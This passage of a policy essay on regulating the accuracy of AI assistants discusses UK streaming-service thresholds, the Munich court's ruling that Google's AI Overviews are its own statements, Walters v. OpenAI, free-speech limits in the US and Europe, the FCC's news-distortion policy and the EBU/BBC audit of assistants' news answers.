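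The designation took effect on 1 April 2026. In May, Ofcom's *Stronger protections for UK audiences under new content and accessibility standards* (2026) set out a draft code whose news rules, including due accuracy, come largely from the Broadcasting Code. Ofcom expected to finish the code by the end of the year. According to the UK government's *UK’s video-on-demand services to have enhanced Ofcom regulation*, the code takes effect a year after publication, so services will probably not have to comply before the end of 2027.

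Ministers also considered turnover, catalogue size and spending on content, but thought them poorer measures of popularity. They wanted to spare small services that might struggle to comply. Both reasons apply equally to assistants.

The method of counting needs more work. Under the UK government's *The On-demand Programme Services (Tier 1 Services) Regulations 2026* (2026), a user is someone who uses the service to watch a programme, and a service's size is its average number of monthly users,

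$$\bar U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} U_m$$

where $U_m$ is the number of UK users in month $m$ and $n$ is 12, or the number of months since launch if that is smaller. An assistant with 200,000 users a month for nine months and 1.2 million a month for the next three averages 450,000. It stays outside the rules while more than a million people use it. A rival that launched three months ago and has had 600,000 users a month falls inside at once. Chatbots can gain users very quickly, so a law on assistants would do better to average the latest three months for everyone.

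The regulations also do not count people who reach a streaming service through a user-to-user service, where users share content with each other. Ministers wanted to protect individual channels on video-sharing platforms, whose audiences can vary widely from month to month. The same exception in a law on assistants would leave out everyone who uses Grok inside X or Meta AI inside WhatsApp.

There would be another gap if a developer supplied one model to a hundred small apps with 10,000 users each. A million people would get answers from that model, but no app would come near the threshold. Lawmakers could close the gap by adding up users across every service that runs the model, but they would then have to decide what obligations the developer has.

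Streaming is a weaker precedent for accuracy rules than it looks. Netflix carries hardly any news, and the news on ITVX and Channel 4's service comes from newsrooms that already follow the Broadcasting Code. Streaming is more useful as an example of Parliament extending an accuracy rule to foreign companies without giving them broadcasting licences. Parliament did this after audiences had moved to streaming. Each month, 85% of UK adults use a video-on-demand service, compared with 67% who watch live television. Assistants are nowhere near that level of use for news, although they may be for questions in general.

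The table applies the three lines to some invented wrong answers.

| Wrong answer | News, elections and health only | Grounded answers only | Large services only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A polling date, from a large assistant that did not search | Inside | Outside | Inside |
| A museum's opening hours, from a large assistant that searched | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| A medicine dose, from a small health app that searched | Inside | Inside | Outside |
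| The Victoria line in a story set in 1950, from a large assistant | Outside | Outside | Inside |

Size, function and topic each work poorly alone but better together. Size would decide which companies have the duty, function would decide which of their answers it covers, and topic would decide how accurate those answers must be, as the draft standard already provides. The health app is still hard to place, because few people use it but one wrong dose could kill somebody. The streaming rules suggest a solution. They cover the on-demand services that ITV, Channel 4 and the other commercial public service broadcasters use for their public service programmes, regardless of audience size. Ministers could likewise designate assistants that specialise in medicine or law.

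### The Munich case

Munich Regional Court I issued the most detailed ruling on who is responsible for an assistant's answer. The judgment, LG München I (2026), also records how Google handled the complaint.

On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for Verlagshaus24, the online shop of a Munich publishing house, together with the German word for a scam. Google's autocomplete suggests that word to people who type the shop's name. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It accused the publisher and a subsidiary of luring customers into subscription traps, changing names to avoid being traced and failing to unlock digital content that customers had paid for. A second search on 26 January produced a different text with similar accusations and a new one about invoices for services after telephone calls that never took place.

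Both overviews cited a law firm's warning about a different business. The software had confused the publishers with unrelated companies, and none of the linked pages connected them.

The publishers' lawyers complained on 2 February, by letter and by email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyers to a web form, so they submitted the complaint again. On 10 February, a search still brought up an overview with similar main points. On 24 February, 22 days after the first letter, Google asked for more information.

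The same searches later produced an overview with a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google argued that this ended the case because revision through machine learning had made the old text unavailable. The judges disagreed because Google could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the old claims again. Google also had not signed an undertaking with a penalty attached, the usual way for a German defendant to show that it will not repeat a violation.

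On 28 May, the court granted an interim injunction against most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. It rejected two of the publishers' requests. The first concerned a claim that they worked with a debt collector. The judges did not consider this claim damaging enough to require Google to prove it, and the publishers had not disproved it. The second concerned an allegation that appeared in neither overview.

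### Why the court treated the overview as Google's own statement

German law separates people who cause a violation directly from those who contribute to it. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that courts have long put search engines in the second group, so they are liable only after someone notifies them of a manifest infringement. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, gave its reasons in 2018. People need search engines to find things on the internet, and a duty to check every page in advance could put search companies out of business. These companies also have no relationship with the people who wrote those pages and usually can't find out whether what they wrote is true.

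LG München I decided that neither reason applied to AI Overviews. People can navigate the internet with ordinary links, so an overview is convenient but dispensable. Google can also check an overview without contacting anybody, by comparing it with the pages it is based on. The court concluded that the overview was Google's own statement because it answered the question with a "Yes", arranged the material under headings found in none of the sources, and ended with advice on what to do. Above all, it contained claims that none of the sources had made, and only Google could influence the algorithms that produced them.

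Google replied that sensible users could see from the links that the information came from other people, and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges accepted that users could check the links but did not think this helped Google. German press law already protects people against a false front page even if the article inside corrects it, because many readers only see the front page. The overviews made sense on their own and carried no sign that they might be unreliable, so readers had little reason to look further. The court added that if everybody had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it. IPSO reasoned similarly about the Sun's headline on the Queen and Brexit.

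The court did not decide whether Google must check overviews before anyone complains. It thought a duty to check might arise only after notice, but the publishers had given notice twice, so the question did not affect the outcome. The court refused to limit the duty to obvious violations, because the publishers could then have been left with nobody to sue. The source websites had never made the false claims, and Google could have said the error was not obvious.

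Waiting for someone to report an error is tolerable, if slow, when a company finds lies about itself. It works much less well for an accuracy duty, because no one affected by a wrong polling date is regularly searching for it. A voter may not notice and report the mistake until after the polls have closed. A duty to check answers beforehand is therefore more important for general facts than for reputations, at least on subjects where an error can do serious harm.

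Like the press duty to correct, the injunction did not depend on fault by Google. The ruling also gives some support to the claim in *Law Proofing the Future* that existing law can cope with language models, since the judges relied on general civil law and did not need an AI statute. But they could rely on it only because the falsehoods damaged an identifiable business. Even the publishers could not use data protection law, because it covers only natural persons.

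### Google's objections and the other German rulings

Google said in June 2026 that it would appeal the ruling, which was not yet final, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026). A spokesperson quoted in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not the basic way AI Overviews displays web content. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* notes that the company did not explain what counts as a narrow error.

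The objection has some merit. We can't tell from two bad overviews how often the feature goes wrong, and the court had no figures on that. The court didn't need error rates to stop Google from repeating particular false claims, but a regulator deciding on a penalty would. Google's other argument is less persuasive. According to Security Management, Google said the overviews are designed to reflect information that exists on the web, but the central accusation in this case was on none of the linked pages.

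Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a very different view of Google's AI answers. A perfume company had sued because the answers named cheap imitations of its perfumes. In LG Berlin II (2026), the judges held that Google did not control the content of the answers and only created the technical conditions for presenting what other websites had written. That description of how the software works is hard to reconcile with the Munich judgment, but the legal questions differ. A trade mark owner has to show that the defendant used the mark in its own commercial communication, and a company can produce a text without using it to advertise anything. The perfume company had also made clear that it was not complaining about a failure to act after notice.

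Vetrugno sees German courts converging on liability, and mentions rulings from Hamburg on a chatbot's fabrication and from Hamm on unfair competition. The Berlin decision and, to a lesser extent, a Frankfurt ruling of September 2025 make that view look premature. The Frankfurt court, whose ruling is summarised in PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, accepted in principle that a false AI Overview could be unlawful but dismissed a surgeon's case because the overview was not false. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which will probably have the first chance to settle the question. The Munich injunction cannot reach that court because German procedure ends appeals over interim injunctions one level lower.

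### Walters v. OpenAI

In the United States, a Georgia state court gave OpenAI much more credit for its warnings in *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided in May 2025. Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun news website, had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit. Its summary said that Mark Walters, a radio host who had nothing to do with the case, was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. ChatGPT also gave Riehl warnings, including that it could not open the link he had supplied. Riehl soon found out that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

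The judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact, given the warnings in the conversation, OpenAI's general disclaimers and what Riehl already knew. She also found that Walters had not shown OpenAI was negligent, because the company had worked to reduce such errors and had told users that some would remain. Walters had also suffered no loss.

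The two courts disagree less than the results suggest. Walters wanted damages, for which he had to prove fault, over a statement that one person read and did not believe. The publishers in Munich wanted Google to stop showing a statement to anyone who entered the search, and they did not have to prove fault. The courts mainly disagree about general warnings, which helped OpenAI but would not have helped Google. Under the draft standard, a general notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes would not count, but the warning that ChatGPT could not open Riehl's link would, because it gave him a reason to distrust that particular summary.

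*Walters* is a trial court's decision, so other courts need not follow it. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over facts closer to those of the Munich case. The company alleges that an AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. If it can prove this, Google could not argue that nobody believed the answer. American free-speech law may still limit what a court or legislature can do about such answers.

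### Dividing responsibility

Google built the model, ran the search and displayed the answer, so the Munich judges did not have to divide responsibility between companies. Often several companies are involved in producing an answer. For example, a budgeting app might run its assistant on another company's model. The assistant might then tell a user, citing a local newspaper, that applications for a council grant close on 30 June, when in fact they closed on 3 June.

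The app's owner should have to correct the answer, whatever caused the mistake. It chose the model, wrote the instructions, selected the search tool and presumably keeps the conversation logs. It is also the only company involved whose name the user is sure to know. LG München I used similar reasoning when it held Google responsible as the company that had introduced the AI and offered it to the public. Having to correct the answer doesn't imply that the owner was careless. An owner that relies on a well-tested model is in much the same position as Mail Online in the Dyson case.

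Suppose the newspaper had the right date and the model changed 3 June to 30 June. Penalizing the app's owner would then punish the company least able to fix the fault. Only the developer can retrain the model, and it can see the same error in many customers' products. The developer should therefore have its own duty of care, including testing how often the model misreads documents, telling customers about known faults and repairing them. The law should impose this duty directly, because if it were left to contracts, large developers would probably write terms that pass the risk to small apps, much as their consumer terms leave checking to the user.

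The newspaper is responsible only for its own article. If it printed the wrong date, 30 June, its readers can complain to it or its regulator, and the app's owner still has to correct the assistant's answer once it learns of the error. If the article was right, the newspaper has done nothing wrong, though its name now appears beside a false date. A company also cannot shift the blame to its sources whenever they give its answer some support. In the Munich case, Google pointed to angry customer reviews of the publisher. The court said that Google had turned the complaints into its own statements and had not shown that it or its AI had checked them. Google could more easily have defended an answer that made clear the complaints came from a few anonymous reviewers.

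To work out who contributed what, an investigator needs an answer record, which is a stored copy of the prompt, the answer, its sources, the model version and the time. Without that record the investigator has little evidence, because nobody can reliably repeat an answer, as LG Berlin II noted. In Munich, Google did not accept that it had shown the disputed overviews, so the publishers had to prove it with emailed copies and a printout of a results page.

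An investigator with the record would first look for the false date in the sources. If it is not there, the model or the app's settings produced it, and rerunning the question with other settings may show which. The user's wording can also contribute, which the investigator could test by asking the same system the question 20 times in the user's words and 20 times in neutral ones. If the false date appears 14 times with the user's wording and once with the neutral wording, the user's wording clearly contributed.

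Asking a leading question does not make the user responsible for the answer. People ask leading questions all the time, often because they have heard a rumour and want to know if it is true. "Is this company a scam?" is a reasonable question, and if an assistant tends to answer yes, its provider should find that fault in testing. In the Munich case, the leading word came from Google's own autocomplete.

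But if someone deliberately gets the assistant to produce a falsehood, for example by telling it to pretend that the deadline is 30 June, and then complains about the result, the regulator should treat the answer like any other fiction and reject the complaint. A user who passes the invented answer off as genuine is responsible for doing so. People who publish an assistant's genuine mistake without checking it are also responsible for publishing it. Had Riehl printed the summary, Walters could have sued him too, and could have shown that far more people had read it.

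## Choosing a legal basis that free-speech law allows

When a regulator orders a company to correct an AI assistant's answer, it interferes with what the company publishes, so free-speech law limits how a country can impose an accuracy duty. Courts have let governments interfere far more with broadcasters than with newspapers. The US Supreme Court gave the classic reasons in two cases, five years apart, about people who wanted to reply to an attack.

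### Red Lion and Tornillo

In 1964, a radio station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast a preacher's attack on the journalist Fred Cook. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, ordered the station to give Cook free airtime to reply. The station argued that this violated the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. In *Red Lion v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court sided with the FCC without dissent. *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) involved a union leader running for the Florida legislature who demanded space in the Herald to answer hostile editorials, as a state law entitled him to do. The Court struck down that law, also without dissent, in an opinion that doesn't mention *Red Lion*.

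The *Red Lion* judges relied mainly on scarcity. More people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, so the government had to choose between them and could require those it chose to serve the public. The judges put the rights of viewers and listeners above those of the station. In a 1978 case about indecent language, the court also relied on reach, because broadcasts enter the home and children can easily hear them. In *Tornillo*, it objected that the reply law made newspapers spend money and give up space, might lead editors to avoid controversy, and replaced editors' judgement with the government's.

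An assistant resembles a newspaper on scarcity because it needs no broadcast spectrum. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, but the government doesn't ration the chips and capital they need. Tornillo's side had similarly argued that few newspapers could survive economically, since many American cities had only one left. The Supreme Court took that argument seriously but ruled against him.

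The licensing rationale for broadcasters' obligations would also exclude ChatGPT. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman since January 2025, explains in a letter published by the FCC that broadcasters originally got their spectrum free and that their public interest obligations come with the licence. He distinguishes broadcasters from cable shows, podcasts and online platforms.

An assistant's reach is harder to classify. A popular one has a larger audience than most television channels, but each person has to ask a question and receives a separate answer. In 1997, the Supreme Court refused to apply the broadcasting cases to the internet, partly because people seldom come across online content by accident.

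An assistant clearly differs from a newspaper only in editorial judgement. Nobody at OpenAI decides to publish a particular wrong date, and correcting it takes no space from another story. Companies do make other choices about their models. At a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel (2026), Corbin Barthold of the technology trade group NetChoice gave the examples of whether a model has a sense of humour and how firmly it contradicts a mistaken user. Those choices are plausibly expressive, but a wrong polling date is not an expressive choice, and a company that warns users about such errors can hardly claim it intended this one. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court relied on *Tornillo* to protect social media companies' choices about which posts to show. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who agreed with the result, questioned whether that protection would cover decisions a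 company had handed over to AI.

### Whether an answer counts as speech

The First Amendment would hardly matter if an assistant's answers were not speech. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, came close to that view in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia had sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company asked Conway to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. She was not prepared to call the output speech at that stage, and said the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech" (quoted by midwesterncitizen in *When Chatbots Talk*).

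This ruling decided much less than people often suggest when they cite it as holding that AI output is unprotected. According to the Free Speech Center, Conway also held that the company could rely on its users' right to receive what the chatbots wrote. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* called the decision a "punt". The parties later settled, so no appeals court ruled on it.

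Other cases have not settled the point. The law firm Davis+Gilbert contrasts *Garcia* with the Georgia ruling in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which suggested that chatbot output could be expressive. OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defence against a widow who alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the Florida State University shooting that killed her husband. She was still contesting that defence in October 2026, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In August, a federal court in San Jose treated social media companies' recommendations as unprotected, a ruling that Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) strongly criticised. If other courts agree with the ruling, a company might find it harder to claim protection for text that software selects, although recommending posts is different from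 answering a question.

The users' rights may matter more than the companies'. Barthold pointed out that Americans have a right to read Aristotle, even though he is dead and has no First Amendment rights himself. Lawyers now cite the audience's interest to resist regulation of AI, although the Supreme Court relied on it in *Red Lion* to justify regulating broadcasters. The civil liberties group FIRE (2025) warned in the *Garcia* case that, without constitutional protection for AI output, the government would have "almost limitless power" over the information assistants provide. The digital rights group EFF also wants protection, but accepts regulation that is properly tailored to a harm.

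Even false statements have some protection in the United States. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and its lead opinion rejected any general exception to free-speech protection for false statements. Defamation, fraud and misleading advertising remain punishable. Judges seem more likely than not to treat an AI assistant's answers as protected speech, and if they did, a law requiring every assistant to get its facts right would probably fail.

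### What Article 10 allows

The UK has more room to impose such obligations. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression, but says that exercising it "carries with it duties and responsibilities". A restriction must have a basis in law, serve a listed aim, such as protecting the rights of others, and be necessary in a democratic society, which largely means proportionate. The article also expressly lets states license "broadcasting, television or cinema enterprises".

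Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows states to license broadcasters, but the European Court of Human Rights has never treated this as an unlimited power. In 1993, it ruled against Austria's public broadcasting monopoly, partly because technical progress had weakened the argument from scarcity. The court does accept strong measures. In 2022, it upheld Moldova's decision to revoke the licence of NIT, a television channel that had repeatedly broken a rule on balanced news and had already received lighter penalties. Falsehood alone does not remove Article 10 protection. Ukraine convicted a lawyer, Salov, for handing out a few copies of a forged newspaper that reported the death of a presidential candidate, and the court found in 2005 that the conviction violated Article 10.

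Assistants are not on the list of enterprises that states may license, so a licence for them would have to pass the ordinary test of necessity. A government would struggle to show that it needed a licence when a duty to correct errors might be enough. That duty is much more likely to pass the test, particularly if it covers only significant errors, makes correction the first remedy and allows an appeal to a court. In a 2013 case on political advertising, the Strasbourg court accepted protecting the democratic process as a legitimate aim, which would help to justify strict accuracy rules for polling dates. But the court thought that online material lacked television's immediate impact, so a government could not simply reuse its arguments for regulating broadcasters.

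The EU already regulates AI companies without licensing them as broadcasters. *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (Kuenzler and Schmid, 2025) describes two main laws. The AI Act places duties such as documentation and testing on developers, while the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess risks to civic discourse, including risks from language models built into them. Fines can reach 7% of worldwide turnover under the AI Act and 6% under the Digital Services Act. Kuenzler and Schmid argue that neither law was designed for models that influence political opinions. The laws also don't give users of general-purpose assistants a right to an accurate answer.

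### What happened to the American accuracy rule

The usual objection to such a right is that governments could use it to influence AI assistants' answers. The FCC's policy on "news distortion" offers a way to test this objection, because it is an official rule against false news in a country that strongly protects speech.

The FCC first stated the policy in 1949 and began applying it to individual cases in 1969. It did so warily, declaring that year that it was "not the national arbiter of the truth", a line that the press-freedom group RCFP (2025) quoted in testimony to the Senate. Barrett, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Petition for Special Relief*, set out four things that a complainant has to show:

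- the broadcaster distorted the news deliberately, since "mere inaccuracy" is not enough
- there is evidence beyond the broadcast itself
- the distortion concerned a significant event and more than an incidental detail
- the owners, senior managers or news managers were involved

Suitable evidence of distortion includes written instructions from managers, unused footage or proof of a bribe, according to the FCC's *Opposition of Federal Communications Commission to Petition for Writ of Mandamus* (2026). An assistant's errors would almost never qualify as distortion, because they are seldom deliberate. Among broadcasts, the FCC found distortion in only eight cases between 1969 and 2019, just one of them after 1985. The cases typically involved staged or invented events.

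The policy became much more prominent in 2025. In January, shortly before the change of administration, FCC staff dismissed complaints about CBS's editing of an interview with Kamala Harris and ABC's handling of a presidential debate. They also dismissed a challenge to a Fox station's licence that rested partly on false statements about the 2020 election. Days after becoming chairman, Carr reopened the complaints against CBS and ABC but not the Fox challenge. CBS's owner, Paramount, was then waiting for the FCC to approve its merger with Skydance. The FCC approved it that July, after Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman to examine complaints of bias at CBS.

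In September 2025, Carr raised news distortion over a monologue by the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. "We can do this the easy way or the hard way," he said, and ABC suspended Kimmel within hours. Carr disputes critics' accounts of what he threatened. Barrett and colleagues, who include former FCC chairmen appointed by presidents of both parties, asked the FCC to abolish its news distortion policy. They would keep only its hoax rule, which covers reports of crimes or catastrophes that a broadcaster knows are false and that foreseeably cause substantial public harm. FCC staff dismissed the petition in June 2026 because it did not fit any procedure in the rules. *DC Circuit Won't Force FCC Action on News Distortion Policy* (Coats, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court refused in September to make the agency act because the petitioners had other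 remedies.

Threats continued through 2026. In March, after President Trump complained about war coverage, Carr warned that stations running "hoaxes and news distortions" could lose their licences (Bloomberg Government, *FCC's Carr Threatens Broadcast Licenses Over News Coverage*, 2026). In August, Trump called for the FCC to deal with "fake polls" (Fortune, 2026). The strongest case for intervention came in October, when Carr targeted broadcasters that had aired election polls the pollster said were fabricated (Rowe, *FCC head Brendan Carr targets broadcasters for airing false polls*, 2026). The polls were false, but a station that believed them had made an inaccurate report, which the policy expressly does not punish.

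The FCC's most drastic step was to order early licence reviews for eight ABC stations in the spring of 2026, the day after Trump called for Kimmel's dismissal. The stations were not due for renewal until 2028. The FCC gave a different official basis for these reviews, linking them to an investigation of diversity practices at ABC's owner, Disney. On 25 November, a district judge blocked the reviews as probable retaliation for protected speech and said it was "not a close case" (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). The FCC says it will appeal (Butts, 2026, *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss*).

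The objection is therefore strong. The rule was written so that almost nobody could break it, but it still gave Carr a way to frighten broadcasters. Strict standards of proof did not help because he never had to prove anything. However, the ABC reviews suggest that the licence mattered more than the accuracy rule, since Carr could threaten the licence just as easily over hiring practices. An accuracy duty without a licence would remove much of that power.

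### Official demands for truthful AI

Governments have started asking for truthful AI. Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models must be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis" and must acknowledge uncertainty where evidence is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be neutral and not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

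The truthfulness principle would fit easily into the draft standard for assistants. The neutrality principle shows the danger, because it labels one side's ideas as dogma. The order applies only to what the government buys, and a buyer can normally specify what it wants. But a company may not want to maintain separate models for agencies and everyone else, so the terms could also affect ordinary users.

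A second order, in December 2025, targeted state laws that "require AI models to alter their truthful outputs". It directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, to explain when federal law against deception overrides them. Officials applying that phrase must first decide which outputs were truthful. They could disagree, for example, about whether a state law on discrimination in hiring tools requires a model to lie or to correct a fault.

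China has the most explicit accuracy rule. A draft from April 2023 would have imposed an outcome duty by requiring AI-generated content to be "true and accurate". The final Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since that August, impose a conduct duty instead: providers must take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable. On its own, this duty is milder than Ofcom's Rule 5.1. But the same article also requires content to uphold "core socialist values". In addition, services capable of influencing public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the state. As with the FCC, the government's control comes mostly from powers other than the accuracy rule.

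### Limiting the lever

A simple calculation shows why those surrounding powers matter. Suppose an official threatens a company over an answer. The company will give in if

$$pL + c > v$$

where $p$ is the chance that the penalty survives in court, $L$ is the size of the penalty, $c$ is the cost of fighting and $v$ is what the company gains by standing by its answer. If a licence is worth $500 million, the chance is 2% and the legal costs are $3 million, the company gives in unless the answer is worth more than $13 million to it. Few answers are. If the most it can lose over one answer is $100,000 and a hearing costs $20,000, the figure falls to $22,000. Companies also care about principle and reputation, which raise $v$, but a weak threat can clearly work when the penalty is large enough. A regulator should therefore have only small penalties for individual answers and keep heavy ones for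 persistent carelessness, shown by an audit of many answers.

A regulator's independence limits who can make the threat. Carr told senators in December 2025 that the FCC was not formally an independent agency. Ofcom is more independent of ministers. They appoint its chair but do not decide its cases, and the GB News judgment shows that broadcasters can defeat it in court. But the Online Safety Act lets ministers direct changes to Ofcom's codes on grounds such as national security, and a law on assistants should leave that power out. The royal charter on press regulation is better protected, because changing it requires a two-thirds majority in both Houses of Parliament.

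A narrow factual test also helps if an independent body applies it. It would cover claims that evidence can settle, such as a date, a vote or a quotation, and exclude rankings, predictions and opinions. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded explanations from four technology companies because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism, suggesting that the rankings might deceive consumers. Under a narrow test, his complaint would fail because the ranking is an opinion. Officials could still limit their complaints to errors that embarrass them, so the regulator should choose part of its caseload from random samples.

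The companies are also a source of capture. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that technology-specific rules tend to favour established firms, because these firms care more about the details than the public does and have more influence over them. Google could afford an elaborate system of certificates that a new competitor could not. This is a good reason for short rules and a size threshold.

### Three legal bases

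A statute can compel the most, because Parliament could require every assistant above a certain size to keep answer records, correct significant errors and submit to audits, whether or not its provider agreed. A provider could avoid these duties by leaving the UK, disabling the feature there or staying under the size threshold, or it could refuse to comply. Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for ignoring its requests under the Online Safety Act, but 4chan had already sued Ofcom in the United States, arguing that its demands violated the First Amendment. OpenAI and Google would risk much more by refusing, because they have offices, staff and customers in Britain.

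Contractual self-regulation, the method IPSO uses, can cover anything the parties agree to, including the wording of corrections and access to internal records, without the state ever having to judge an assistant's answer. This makes it attractive where free-speech law is strict. However, companies can refuse to sign, or leave when the contract expires. Impress shows that official recognition of a regulator does little to get publishers to join unless they also have an incentive.

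Ireland gave newspapers a better incentive to join its Press Council. Under the Defamation Act 2009, when a newspaper claimed that it had published fairly and reasonably, courts could consider whether it had followed the Council's code. All the national newspapers joined. A similar law could give members of an AI scheme credit for having taken care when someone sues them. Public contracts could also encourage companies to join, and so could licensing deals if the BBC and other publishers sold access to their news only to members. Public contracts would need safeguards, though, because ministers usually write the terms, and the order on "woke AI" also works through public contracts.

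Enforcing a company's promise to consumers requires no new regulator. If a company publishes a code promising, for instance, to correct confirmed errors within two days and then fails to do so, consumer law penalises it for misleading people. Since April 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for unfair practices without going to court. American authorities have already acted on claims about AI accuracy. In 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies over its claim that its medical summaries had a serious error rate of less than one in 100,000. In 2025, the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but a test found it was 53% accurate.

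Consumer law fits the First Amendment best, since misleading advertising has no protection. But it can hold a company only to what it has promised. A company can most easily avoid it by promising nothing, or by saying only that it "strives for accuracy", and OpenAI's warning to users moves in that direction. Consumer law can also be used for political ends. Bailey relied on it in Missouri, and Trump sued CBS over the Harris interview under a Texas consumer statute, a case that Paramount settled for $16 million. An authority should therefore check whether the company did what its code promised, such as correcting errors within two days, and leave the accuracy of individual answers to someone independent.

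For the UK, statute is the best basis. Article 10 can permit it, and the other two bases, consumer promises and contracts, depend on companies volunteering. The statute could let an approved self-regulator handle ordinary complaints. Ofcom has done this for broadcast advertising since 2004, leaving complaints to the Advertising Standards Authority while keeping the power to intervene. In the United States, it is safer to rely on companies' promises to consumers and use contracts to add duties that companies would not otherwise advertise. American users would then have a right to accuracy only if a company chose to offer one.

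## Measuring how accurate an assistant is

A regulator that reserves heavy penalties for persistent carelessness has to know how often an assistant is wrong. Media regulators have little practice at measuring error rates. When viewers complain about a bulletin, Ofcom watches it, hears from the broadcaster and decides whether the bulletin broke the code, but it doesn't calculate what share of the broadcaster's reports contain mistakes.

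That method suits television, because one bad report can mislead a million people. If an assistant writes ten million factual answers a day, its critics can always find a terrible one and its owner can find thousands of good ones. Google suggested that the Munich errors were unusual, but testing that claim would have required an audit, in which someone checks a sample of answers and estimates how often the assistant is wrong. An audit doesn't help a person whom an assistant has falsely called a fraud, so a regulator would still have to rule on individual answers.

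### Ofcom's trial of AI monitoring

Ofcom is considering how to analyse content in bulk. RadioToday's *Ofcom to test AI on broadcast news* (2026) reports that the regulator's 2026/27 AI strategy includes a pilot of large language models to analyse news content, and to analyse online content in support of its work on prominence (how easily audiences can find public service programmes). According to RadioToday, this could mean software analysing scripts, transcripts and web articles. The pilot covers media content, not assistants' answers, but similar software could analyse those answers even more easily because they are already text.

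A model of this kind is better at finding suspicious items than at measuring how many there are. Let $p$ be the true share of items with a significant inaccuracy, $s$ the share of those that the model flags, and $f$ the share of sound items that it flags by mistake. Altogether it flags

$$a = sp + f(1-p)$$

If 2% of items are inaccurate and the model flags 90% of them, along with 5% of the accurate ones, it flags 6.7% of all items. That is more than three times the true rate of inaccuracy, and nearly three quarters of the flagged items are accurate. Ofcom could correct for this by having staff check a random sample by hand, including items the model didn't flag, to estimate $s$, the share of inaccurate items the model flags, and $f$, the share of accurate items it flags.

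### The EBU and BBC study

The BBC led the best-known audit of AI assistants, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025). Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 public service broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions were based on audiences' actual searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and were not meant to trick the assistants. The organisers kept the questions that the most broadcasters had covered. Finland's Yle ran the test in two languages, so there were 2,760 possible answers. Refusals, technical failures and absent raters reduced that to 2,709.

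The broadcasters had 271 of their journalists rate the answers without telling them which assistant had written each one. Besides accuracy, sourcing and the other criteria already described, the journalists checked whether the assistant had added a slant missing from its source. They could record no issues, some issues or significant issues on each criterion. A significant inaccuracy was one that "could materially mislead the reader", which is close to IPSO's test. The journalists judged every answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it.

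They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, against 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Including minor issues, 81% of all answers had a problem.

The 45% figure includes sourcing problems, and an answer with no link to a source can still be true. People often quote the figure as an error rate, which the EBU encouraged in its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025). Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, three times the share of any other assistant, and without Gemini the overall figure would have been about 34%. The share of answers with accuracy problems was between 18% and 22% for all four assistants, so 20% is the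 relevant figure for an accuracy duty.

The number is still bad because many of these errors were elementary. Copilot named Francis as the current pope in an answer that also gave the date of his death. It relied on a 2006 BBC article to tell someone worried about bird flu that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Perplexity invented two quotations about a strike by Birmingham's refuse collectors and altered a third. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them. The draft standard's rules on up-to-date information and quotation would cover all of these errors.

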